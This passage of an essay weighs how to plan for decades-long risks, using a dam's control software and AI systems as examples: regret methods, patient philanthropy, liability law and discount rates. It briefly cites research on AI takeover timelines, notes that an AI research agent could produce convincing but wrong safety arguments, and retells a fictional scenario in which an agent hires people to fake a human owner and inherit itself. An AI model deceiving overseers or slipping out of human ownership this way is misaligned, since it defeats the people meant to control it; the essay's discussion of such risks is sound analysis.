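Suppose the team had never considered the modest plan. Heavy effort's greatest regret would be $80 million and minimal effort's $150 million, so the team would choose heavy effort. An engineer then suggests a fully modular system. It would lose only $10 million if users' needs changed, but $260 million without maintainers and $200 million in each of the other two futures. The team would not choose it, because its greatest regret is $200 million. But it loses so little if needs change that heavy effort's greatest regret, now in that future, rises to $170 million. Minimal effort's greatest regret is still $150 million,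 so the team would switch to minimal effort, although neither plan has changed.

Mogensen and Thorstad would avoid this by using a fixed standard. Under the $120 million limit, heavy effort is acceptable in three futures and minimal effort in two, whether or not anyone mentions the modular system. They think a fixed standard is especially suitable for catastrophes. If every plan would let the valley flood in some future and do equally badly, each would have zero regret there even though the people in the valley would drown.

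The RAND researchers defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives. An official who will have to answer for a dam has reason to care about this, though preventing the flood seems more important. A better reason to hesitate over a fixed standard is that people have to agree on one, and *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that a diverse group may find it hard to settle how much of each thing would be satisfactory. The exact figure can matter, too. If the team lowered its limit from $120 million to $100 million, heavy effort and the modest plan would tie, with three acceptable futures each.

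### Do the probabilities come back?

The result can also depend on which futures the table includes. In all four, the review fund still exists when people need it. In a fifth future, the software might have no maintainers and the fund might be gone, with losses of $250 million for minimal effort, $230 million for the modest plan and $100 million for heavy effort. Adding this future raises the modest plan's greatest regret to $130 million, so heavy effort becomes the choice, with a greatest regret of $110 million.

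Counting acceptable futures doesn't remove the problem. Under the $120 million limit, heavy effort and the modest plan each pass in four of five futures. But the fund could be lost to theft or inflation. If the team lists these as separate futures, heavy effort passes in five of six and the modest plan in four of six, so heavy effort comes out ahead even though the team has learned nothing new about the dam.

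The objection that Mogensen and Thorstad find hardest to answer is that counting futures gives each one equal weight, which looks very much like giving each one equal probability. That would be odd in a method for planners who don't know enough to assign probabilities. They point out that an early paper on robust planning, published in 1972, openly accepted that its rule of counting acceptable outcomes was equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and considering only whether it was acceptable.

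One response is to test plans against sets of probabilities instead of individual futures. But if a planner judges how credible each probability is, the ordinary rules of probability combine them into a single figure again. For example, someone who thinks the chance of early retirement is either 20% or 80%, and finds the two figures equally credible, should treat it as 50%.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding the problem by denying that any single figure is the right one. The evidence may be too poor to support anything more exact than a range, in which case the share of the range that favours a plan is not the probability that the plan is best. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because planners often describe the probabilities as unknown, as if there were a correct figure to find. The argument also doesn't work for futures themselves, since exactly one of them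 will happen.

Planners can reply that they were never supposed to base the decision on the count. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that their method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to think about. Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) likewise argues that these methods help people set up the decision, which standard decision theory neglects. At the Californian water agency, the most useful finding was that the plan failed when three particular conditions occurred together. Adding more wet futures to the sample would not have changed that finding, but it would have changed the comparison between 120 failures and 30, which is the sort of figure managers remember.

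Another reply is that probabilities cause much less trouble when they enter at the end of the analysis. Planners can ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another, as the dam team did with the 70% figure. RAND used this approach in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Its researchers ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 unknowns. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured people. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that Congress would pay those people nothing. Under almost any other assumption, the guarantee saved money, and Congress renewed it.

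This is the more convincing reply, because people can often agree that a probability lies above or below some level even when they can't agree on the figure. But it still requires some judgement about probability, because the 70% result depends on the other three futures being equally likely. If a long life with maintainers has a 45% chance, a change in needs 10% and a long life without maintainers 5%, minimal effort has a slightly lower expected loss than the modest plan, even though early retirement is only 40% likely. A team confident that its software will have good maintainers could reasonably do less.

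Planners accept that choosing the futures involves judgement. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* calls the charge of arbitrariness "justified" but says there are methods for selecting relevant scenarios. One safeguard is to test a promising plan against futures outside the original sample. In their 2000 study of carbon taxes and subsidies, for example, Lempert and David Robalino used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a far larger number. Such an analysis ends with a search of the remaining combinations for cases that would overturn the recommendation.

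This kind of search cannot find a future that the model has no way to represent. A plan that does well in all the futures people have imagined might also be more likely to hold up in those they haven't. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) mention this argument in the journal version of their paper without endorsing it. For the dam team, the argument is plausible in some cases. A hand control on the gates would help in many emergencies that nobody has listed, while a safeguard against one particular software fault would not.

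Some defenders say these methods are practical rules of thumb for institutions and need not be correct as a theory of rational choice. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that a rule of thumb needs a record of success. The methods are too recent to have one for decisions whose effects last a century. Conventional forecasts have often failed in such cases, but we can't infer from those failures which replacement would do better. The reported successes at the water agency and in Congress also come from RAND's accounts of its own work.

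### What researchers have done for AI

Several researchers have recently applied this way of thinking to AI. So far they have mostly produced principles and proposals for institutions.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that governments should be able to act early and on a large scale, revise their rules as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that account for failures spreading from one system to another. It notes that major AI rules already provide for revision but don't specify what information would prompt it. It is unclear, for example, what the European Union would have to learn before it added a system to its list of high-risk uses.

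*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests some signposts for the speed of AI development. If AI systems came to do more than half of AI research, or could finish software projects lasting several weeks without help, planners would need to revise any scenario that assumed slow progress. A long-lived system would also need more routine signposts, such as the date of its last inspection, the number of people who can still repair it and the balance of its review fund.

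Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leading AI companies already have triggers for tightening their safeguards, but that these are internal and deal with each hazard separately. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a range of emergencies. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. The proposal is for organisations that still exist when the emergency happens. With some changes, it could also help with systems that outlast their developers, because an independent trustee could hold the bond and spend it on repairs after the company had closed.

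*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies using AI adopt controls that tighten automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear, and hold reviews every three or six months. Xavier says he hasn't tested the framework.

None of these proposals includes a completed model with results. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, calls for software that would test AI policies in tens of thousands of futures, and reports no known examples of such modelling in AI governance.

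Some related work does have results. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an AGI crisis exercise that RAND ran four times, but people acting out one scenario can't show how a policy performs across thousands. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a completed simulation in which an organisation gives an AI system less authority as the evidence about its behaviour worsens and more as the evidence improves. That resembles an adaptive plan, but the simulation uses artificial data and works by updating probabilities, which the RAND approach tries to do without.

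Climate research shows what a finished analysis could look like. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates each policy's regret under many versions of a climate and economic model and picks the policy whose greatest regret is smallest. It also tries the policy with the lowest average regret, to see whether the choice of rule matters. This is possible because climate researchers have models that link emissions to warming and warming to damage, even though they disagree about the details. Nobody has a comparable model linking a year of AI safety research to the harm a system does forty years later, so the method can't yet be applied to that decision.

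The dam team could build one fairly easily, because it already has simulations of the river and could combine them with different assumptions about staff, funding and the valley's population. The developers of a published AI model could start with a smaller question, such as which safeguards still work after other people modify the weights in various ways.

The 2026 project proposal discusses another difficulty with signposts: when companies and governments keep their work secret, a warning sign may appear too late for people to respond. Even an early warning doesn't help much with a published model, because nobody can change all the copies. Adaptive planning suits the dam much better, if the team has kept the design adjustable and someone is still there to adjust it.

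## The case for leaving the work to later people

Adaptive planning leaves some decisions about the dam to whoever runs it in year twenty. Some researchers and philanthropists would also leave most of the safety work to them, and invest the money until they need it. An engineer in year twenty will know how the river and the software have behaved. She will have better tools, and the valley's residents can tell her what they want. If today's team has invested its budget well, she will also have more to spend.

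A team in 1966 that wanted to protect a dam's controls for sixty years might have filled a warehouse with spare relays and trained people to fit them. It could not have defended the gates against intruders on the internet, which did not yet exist. The dam's owner in 2026 would probably have preferred that the team had left it the money instead.

### Work to do early and work to postpone

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) builds on Toby Ord's argument about when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. Ord compared planning for distant dangers to being nearsighted, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who starts early may therefore spend a decade on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. In 2014, Ord thought that specific research on a distant risk could easily be worth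 less than a tenth as much as the same research done nearer the time.

Ord thought some kinds of work were more valuable if done early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. Training is useful in all the years that follow, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building up people and resources, and doing more of the specific research later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or persuades other people to join in.

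For the dam team, this would mean first training successors and choosing a design they can alter, then working out detailed defences against the floods of year fifty. But how long to postpone the specific work depends on when the danger will arrive. Ord cited a survey in which the experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If the danger comes sooner, it may already be time for specific research.

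### When a dollar should wait

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, argues in a podcast interview that philanthropists should consider investing their money for longer than a human lifetime (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*, 2020). US shares have returned more than 7% a year on average over the past century. Even at 5%, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a hundred years. The trustees who eventually spend it will also know more. A donor two centuries ago couldn't have paid for malaria nets, because nobody yet knew how malaria spreads.

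Trammell adds that the present is unlikely to be the time when money does the most good, just as someone in need whom you pass on the street is unlikely to be the person in the world your money would help most.

But safety work may become less effective while the money grows. At 5% a year, money doubles in about 14 years, so waiting that long does more good only if a dollar spent on safety loses less than half its effect in the meantime. The next table extends the calculation, and its last column allows for a 2% chance each year that the plan collapses, for example because someone steals the fund or the trustees lose interest.

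| Years of waiting | What $1 million becomes at 5% | Share of its effect a dollar must keep | Share it must keep if the plan has a 2% yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $2.0 million | 51% | 67% |
| 28 | $3.9 million | 26% | 45% |
| 50 | $11.5 million | 9% | 24% |
| 100 | $131.5 million | 0.8% | 6% |

A yearly chance of a foundation's collapse of a little under 5% would cancel the whole gain from investing. Wiblin and colleagues list several ways a long-lived foundation might fail, including war, revolution and trustees who come to serve themselves. A foundation might also stay faithful to a purpose that later people find abhorrent. Some do last, though, such as ScotsCare, a London charity that celebrated its 400th anniversary in 2011.

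The table also leaves out harm that happens during the wait. The fault in the dam software described earlier causes 0.2 expected deaths by drowning a year. If the team has $5 million to repair it and invests the money for 14 years instead, it gains about $4.9 million, but the delay causes 2.8 expected deaths, a loss of $28 million at $10 million a life. Investing makes much more sense for a danger that hasn't begun, such as the wear and neglect the team expects after year thirty.

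### Patient and impatient funders

Whether to wait also depends on what others do. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2024) models two funders who support the same cause, one of whom cares less about later benefits. Each has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date, and the patient one pays for everything after that.

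The patient funder sees that the early years already have plenty of money, so each of his dollars does more good if he saves it. The impatient funder knows he will do this, so she can spend even more of her budget early and leave the later years to him.

This matches the dam quite well. The owner needs working gates now and will pay for the first years of upkeep anyway, so a charity that cares about year fifty might do best to save everything for the inspections nobody else will fund. The match is worse for safeguards that people must install at the start, because the benefit in any year of the model depends on how much the two funders spend that year. An early dollar in the model can't prevent permanent damage, though in practice it could do so by paying to filter an AI system's training data before release.

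Critics suspect that much of the money people put aside for charity never reaches anyone. Many American donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them a tax deduction at once and let them choose the charities later. Fortune (2026) criticizes the law for not requiring these funds to pay out anything, and the firms running them for collecting fees on the money they hold. In 2021, US senators proposed a minimum rate of spending. Trammell calculates that if an unusually patient donor controls a tiny share of the money going to his cause, being forced to spend it early would be almost as bad for him as having the government confiscate it.

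Both concerns seem reasonable. A fund for the dam could address them if its terms specified which inspections it will pay for and the year they start. The trustees could then save for decades without having an excuse to put off spending indefinitely.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that a donor could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it if they wanted to. This is a good reply to someone saving for people already alive, but most of the people of year fifty haven't been born, so they can't be given money to invest now.

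### If the danger comes early

Later people can't prevent a disaster that happens before their time. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is an important reason to work now on dangers that might come early, even if they will probably come late.

He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One extra researcher-year is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 in total as on one that will receive 1,000. If advanced AI arrives soon, people will have had less time to work on its safety, so each researcher-year will have counted for more.

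Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that, using the median guesses of a few colleagues. They thought that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the late case would eventually receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so by these guesses an hour aimed at the early case did about three times as much good as an hour aimed at the late case.

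Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in everything done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The size of the future effort therefore doesn't matter. His colleagues thought the late case had already received three times as much work, so he multiplied the same 0.22 by 3 to get 0.66. This makes work on the late case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

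Both results depend on a 2015 estimate of how likely advanced AI is to arrive early rather than late. If early and late arrival were equally likely, the first model would favour work on the early case by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. On either model, someone who expects advanced AI soon therefore has much less reason to wait than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues did.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor take up the same question with newer dates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They imagine that AI systems take over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they ask how much good a given effort would do if that date were right, and call this leverage. They leave open how likely each date is.

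Waiting lets resources grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large after eight years and roughly 6 to 55 times as large after eighteen. More time would also bring better ideas and more attention from governments. But those governments might then solve the problem without any help, and today's safety researchers, many of whom work at or with the leading companies, might lose the influence those ties give them.

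MacAskill and Taylor also consider how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. They each estimated the chances of avoiding various other failures, such as a few people seizing control of the world's resources, and multiplied those chances together. Both rated the 2035 future the most valuable. It was about 30% more valuable than the 2027 future on Taylor's estimates and about 50% more on MacAskill's. On these estimates, researchers should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more there.

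MacAskill and Taylor think people who can start work immediately probably meet this test. Funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. They should plan for a date nearer 2035. For efforts to improve a future without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour 2045. They stress that these are rough guesses and that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord similarly thinks nobody has enough evidence to settle when AI will transform the world, and he recommends a mix of work covering early and late dates.

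MacAskill and Taylor consider delays of at most about twenty years, so many of their "later people" are today's researchers and donors with more experience. That makes waiting much safer than it would be for the dam team, whose successors in year fifty will be strangers.

### How fast will other people's money grow?

MacAskill has since argued for saving on a much larger scale. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss the possibility that a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could earn ten to a hundred times their money by investing. The "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. If those systems could fully replace human researchers, a donor could hire as many as they could afford, without the years it now takes to build an organisation.

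If a donor's money grows tenfold, waiting does more good as long as each dollar keeps more than a tenth of its effect. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that it might not keep that much. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their fortunes will grow just as fast. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, total funding might be $1 trillion a year, and her $10 billion would be 1% of it.

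Cotton-Barratt's rule about doublings gives a similar answer. Adding $1 billion to someone else's $1 billion doubles the total. Adding $10 billion to $990 billion raises the total by only 1%, which does about a seventieth as much good. The $1 trillion total is only an illustration, but new money seems likely. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets.

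According to Manifund, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their present charitable budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would raise that to 30–50%. Manifund runs a platform for charitable grants, so it benefits when people give sooner, but its arguments are good. New organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and early grants let donors learn from their mistakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, thinks donors who wait will find either that everything is lost or that money is no longer scarce.

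MacAskill shares part of the worry about learning. He says his argument might fail if charities can only improve through real-world experience, which AI labour cannot speed up. The same limit applies to the dam. AI researchers in year twenty could analyse twenty years of river records in an afternoon, but only if someone had been measuring the river all that time.

The disagreement is mostly about funding for large, general problems. A rich world might have hundreds of billions of dollars for AI safety and still overlook one old dam, so a dedicated fund could still be valuable even if other donors gave a great deal.

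### Does late repair cost more?

Software engineers have long taught that fixing a fault late is expensive. The best-known version of this claim, usually traced to the American engineer Barry Boehm, is that a repair after delivery can cost a hundred times as much as one made while the team is still deciding what the software should do. If that were generally true, the dam team would have to invest its repair money at 5% a year for about 94 years before waiting broke even.

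Menzies and colleagues tested the idea in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), using records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to resolve problems later. This is strong evidence against treating the hundredfold figure as a law. But the projects all followed the same disciplined development method, and the teams that fixed the faults were still working on the software. A newcomer reading the dam's code in year forty might have no one to ask why it closes the third gate before the second.

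AI could make the stranger's job much easier. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described in 2026 how he used AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days. He averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could read carefully. If engineers can move old software to a new language or machine this quickly, the dam team has less reason to spend heavily now on avoiding software that will become obsolete.

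Bun was a favourable case, however, because its creator was there to direct the work and, as in any port, the old program showed what the new one should do. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, also owns Bun. In year forty, a port of the dam software could copy the old program perfectly and so keep the fault that opens the gates at a river level nobody has yet seen.

AI may also make later research faster. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that research how to make AI systems safer. If agents like these become reliable, people in year twenty could do research that would take today's team far too long. They would still need to check the work, since an agent could produce a convincing safety argument that was wrong. They would also need someone with the power to apply the results to the dam.

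### The repairs nobody wrote down

Easy repairs only help with problems somebody knows about. Suppose the team is short of time and postpones tests for a jammed gate until year three. If it records the decision, a later engineer can run the tests, perhaps in a day with good AI tools. Otherwise, she may see that the gates have passed every test on file and assume someone checked for jams.

Engineers call this kind of postponed work technical debt. A borrower normally knows how much is owed, but safety gaps can build up without anyone knowing the total. The gaps can also interact. A jammed gate might be harmless on its own but deadly when a sensor has also failed. Ten unrecorded gaps make 45 possible pairs, and fifty make 1,225.

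Later tools might find some of these gaps by searching the code. They would have more trouble finding gaps in people's knowledge, such as an assumption that the town would always have a night guard. The team can write down its assumptions and skipped tests in a few weeks, and nobody else can do it as well after the team has gone. The record would be worth making even if every repair it lists could wait.

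### How long the law keeps a developer involved

Someone also needs a reason to do the postponed work. If the dam were in the European Union, three laws would keep its software's developer involved for a time. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts and applies in full from December 2027. The AI Act will impose duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which would probably include software that helps run a dam supplying water or electricity. The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

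| Law | What it provides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker must deal with security weaknesses | At least five years, unless people will use the product for less time |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker must keep each security update available | Ten years, or the rest of the support period if that is longer |
| AI Act | The provider must keep the technical documents | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
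| AI Act | The provider must keep the automatic logs it controls | A suitable period, normally at least six months |
| Product Liability Directive | An injured person can claim compensation | Generally ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear |

Five years is only the minimum support period under the Cyber Resilience Act. The maker must choose a period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product, so software for a sixty-year dam may need far more than five years of updates. But the duty concerns weaknesses an attacker could exploit, so it wouldn't oblige the maker to retrain a forecasting model that became inaccurate because the river changed.

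The law gives even less help once the developer has closed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that is about to stop operating must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users, but it doesn't have to find anyone to take over. The AI Act leaves each country to decide how officials can still get the documents if a provider goes bankrupt within the ten years it must keep them.

A resident who loses her home because of the software in year fifty would normally be about forty years too late to claim from the developer under the directive, though she might still have a claim against the dam's owner under national law. A substantial modification can start a new ten-year period for the modified product, so a company can remain liable if people keep rebuilding the software. Otherwise the period runs out. The time limit therefore gives developers little financial reason to prevent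 harms that appear only after decades.

### Paying for work in forty years

Nuclear power companies face a similar problem, because dismantling a reactor is expensive and happens after it has stopped earning money. US operators must show in advance how they will pay for it. Many pay into a trust that they don't control and can use only for decommissioning. Regulators set a minimum sum, adjust it as costs change and require regular reports on the fund. Operators may take up to 60 years after a reactor closes to finish the work.

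The rules normally set a cautious limit of 2% a year above inflation on the investment returns that operators can assume. The assumed return makes a large difference to the amount they need to set aside. Suppose the dam team wants to pay for inspections that cost $200,000 a year in today's money, starting after year thirty and continuing indefinitely. At 5% above inflation, it would need to set aside about $930,000 now. At 2%, it would need $5.5 million. If the team assumes 5% and gets 2%, the fund will have about a sixth of what it needs at year thirty.

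AI developers have no equivalent duty to fund the safe retirement of their systems. Such a duty would suit the dam, where the owner could estimate the cost of inspection and eventual replacement. It would work much less well for a published model because no trust could pay to repair every copy, so the money would have to go to society's general defences instead.

A fund of this kind also pays for planned work, not for a disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US law caps nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, which ensures that victims get some money quickly but could leave a huge shortfall in compensation after a severe accident. Similarly, a fund big enough to pay for a dam's inspections would be far too small to rebuild the valley if the dam failed.

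### Keeping old models

A later engineer also needs the system itself. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models.

If a strange fault appeared in an old product built on a retired model, researchers could use the model's preserved weights to look for the cause and test whether a new safety method would have caught it. But Anthropic's promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company does, and people may need them most after it has closed. Someone would then have to pay for secure storage and decide who could use the weights, since a thief could run a preserved model as easily as a researcher could.

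Anthropic's commitment is therefore a good way to preserve evidence, and a later institution could extend it. But the commitment doesn't provide people to make repairs using that evidence.

### An imaginary law of inheritance

Hu and Fangting's proposal for ownerless agents is meant to ensure that somebody is always in charge. The proposal is fiction, and no blockchain enforces it. They wrote it as a draft technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-42424, and dated it 20 February 2035.

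Under the imagined rules, every agent on the blockchain must have a designated heir and either a human owner or a community that governs it. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, registered humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent becomes common property.

Hu and Fangting then looked for ways to defeat their own rules, playing both sides with the help of AI language models. A thief could bribe the people who certify deaths and take over the agents of someone still alive. Someone might murder the owner of a valuable agent to get it, because the transfer would happen automatically. Stricter checks would reduce these dangers, but each check adds another institution to a system that people built to avoid needing any. In their last scenario, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks, creates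 a false human owner and makes that "person" its heir, so that it inherits itself with its paperwork in order.

The story doesn't show how likely any of this is. Its most useful lesson is that a name on a form doesn't guarantee that anyone is in control, which applies to much more ordinary cases. The dam's owner might list a "responsible engineer" who retired six years ago, or one who still works there but has never had the password.

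### What can wait

A successor who takes on postponed work needs money, access to the system and the authority to change it. Any of these can be missing when the others are in place. There may be enough money for a review when nobody can find the source code, or an engineer may have the code and know exactly what is wrong but lack the legal right to change the system.

Suppose the team thinks its successor has an 80% chance of having each of these in year fourteen, and that the chances are independent. The chance of having all three is about 51%. The money will have almost doubled by then, but there is only about an even chance that the successor can use it, so on average the team gains essentially nothing by waiting. It would often do better to spend some of the money on making the handover reliable than to leave a larger fund that its successor may be unable to use.

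| Task | Can it wait? | What later people will need |
|---|---|---|
| General research into safer AI | Often, unless the danger may come soon or the work has many stages | Researchers and funding, though not from this team |
| Deciding whether the river should serve power, fish or something else | Yes | Settings they can change, and a body entitled to change them |
| Updating the flood forecasts | Until the river starts to differ from the data | River records, the training code and someone to do the work |
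| Moving the software to new machines | Probably, and it may get cheaper | Source code, tests and permission to replace the old system |
| Repairing a fault that already endangers people | No | Nothing, if the team repairs it now |
| Recording skipped tests and assumptions | No | Somewhere safe to find the record |
| Filtering dangerous material from a model before publication | No | No later repair can reach every copy |
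| Giving people the power to amend an AI-enforced constitution | No | A lawful way to use that power, and a working way to override the AI |

The case for deferral is strongest for the tasks in the first four rows, where later people will have better information and waiting does little harm. Even then, only general research is safe to leave without a particular successor, because many other people have reasons to continue it.

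For the rest, the team can test its arrangements while it is still there. In year eight it could ask the people who will take over to find the records, draw money from the fund, change the forecasting model and close the gates by hand, all without help. If they couldn't, the team would still have two years to find out why.

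## How much a distant harm should count today

A planner is right to budget less than the full cost of flood damage expected in fifty years, provided somebody actually invests the money until then. But this doesn't show that the flood will matter any less to the people it drives from their homes. A discount rate often combines the return on investment with a judgment about how much future harm matters, so people who disagree about whether it should be 2% or 7% may be arguing about different things.

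### The Ramsey rule and four reasons to discount

In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation ought to save. Economists later turned his result into a rule for discounting:

discount rate = pure time preference + responsiveness to wealth × growth

Growth is the yearly rise in what the average person consumes. Responsiveness to wealth measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If it is 1, doubling someone's income halves that benefit, and if it is 2, the benefit falls to a quarter.

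Britain uses this formula. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review of the UK's guidance on public spending, lists the current inputs as 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 for responsiveness and 2% for growth, which give 2.5%. Britain then adds 1% for the risk that a catastrophe or upheaval will wipe out a policy's benefits, bringing the rate to 3.5%.

The reason for pure time preference is impatience. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a survey of experiments which found that adults discount the future by about 33% a year on average, though the estimates vary enormously. At that rate, $1 million in ten years is worth about $58,000 today. Macroeconomic models usually assume a rate nearer 5%. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", and it is hard to see why one person's impatience about her own pleasures should make another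 person's drowning less bad.

**Richer descendants** would get less good from an extra dollar than people do now. In 1968 the economist William Baumol argued for a high discount rate on the grounds that future generations would have several times our income. This argument still gives later people the same weight as anyone else, since a rich person alive today would also get less from the dollar. But if people in year fifty are poorer than we are, an extra dollar would do them more good than it does us, and the growth part of the rate becomes negative.

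There may be no one for a safeguard to protect by the time it is needed, because humans have gone extinct, or only because a valley has emptied or a dam has been demolished. In that case the safeguard has no value, whatever one thinks about future people in general.

**Returns available elsewhere** set a standard that safety spending has to beat. If the money would earn 7% in private business, a project that returns 3% leaves society with less to pass on. *An Intergenerational Issue* (Al Yaqoobi and Ausloos, 2022) explains that in a perfect market the rate of return would equal the rate at which people trade present for future consumption. Taxes and unequal information make the two rates differ, so governments have to choose between them. The argument for using the rate of return is weaker when nobody intends to save the money for the people who will bear the harm.

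| View | Impatience | Richer descendants | Nobody there | Returns elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests of people now alive | Yes, as far as they are impatient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal concern for future people | No | For money, not for lives | Yes | When choosing between uses of money |
| Duties of justice | No | Only for people above the minimum they are owed | Yes, but anyone who is there keeps a full claim | Only if the proceeds reach the people harmed, and not for deaths |
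| Planning under deep uncertainty | Tries several rates | Tries several growth rates | Treats it as one of the futures to test | Tries several returns |
| Leaving the work to later people | Doesn't need it | Often | Yes | Yes, and relies on it most |

Someone can therefore reject impatience completely and still discount flood damage to warehouses at 3%. Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism depends on a very low discount rate for well-being, but a dollar in 2126 can still count for less than a dollar today.

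### What the experts recommend

For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and three colleagues asked more than 200 experts about each part of the discount rate. The median recommendation for long-term public projects was 2% a year, excluding any allowance for a project's own risk. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and about nine in ten could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

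The experts agreed much less about the reasons for their discount rates than about the rates themselves. The median figure for pure time preference was 0.5%, but the most common answer was zero. Most of the experts didn't simply apply the Ramsey rule to their own inputs, and many adjusted for considerations the rule leaves out. An economist who rejects impatience but expects fast growth can arrive at the same 2% rate as one who accepts some impatience but expects slow growth. They might no longer agree if expected growth changed a lot, as it could with advanced AI.

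### Official rates in 2026

US agencies use much higher discount rates than the experts' median when they assess regulations. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulation, they calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 7% rate approximates what private capital earns before tax. When a rule has important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower rate.

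In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced both rates with a single rate of 2%. OMB (2023) started with the average return on government bonds over three decades, 1.7% a year after inflation, and added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the draft had proposed 1.7%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the new guidance also lowered the rate for more distant effects, to 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172.

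The 2% rate lasted little more than a year. An executive order of January 2025 required OMB to reinstate the 2003 guidance, which OMB did in a memorandum it lists under 12 February. In April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 guidance on public investment, which has a standard rate of 7%. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental data, reports that experts questioned whether the order complied with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. As of 9 July 2026, OMB's list showed no later memorandum on Circular A-4, so the 2003 guidance's rates of 3% and 7% still applied to regulations.

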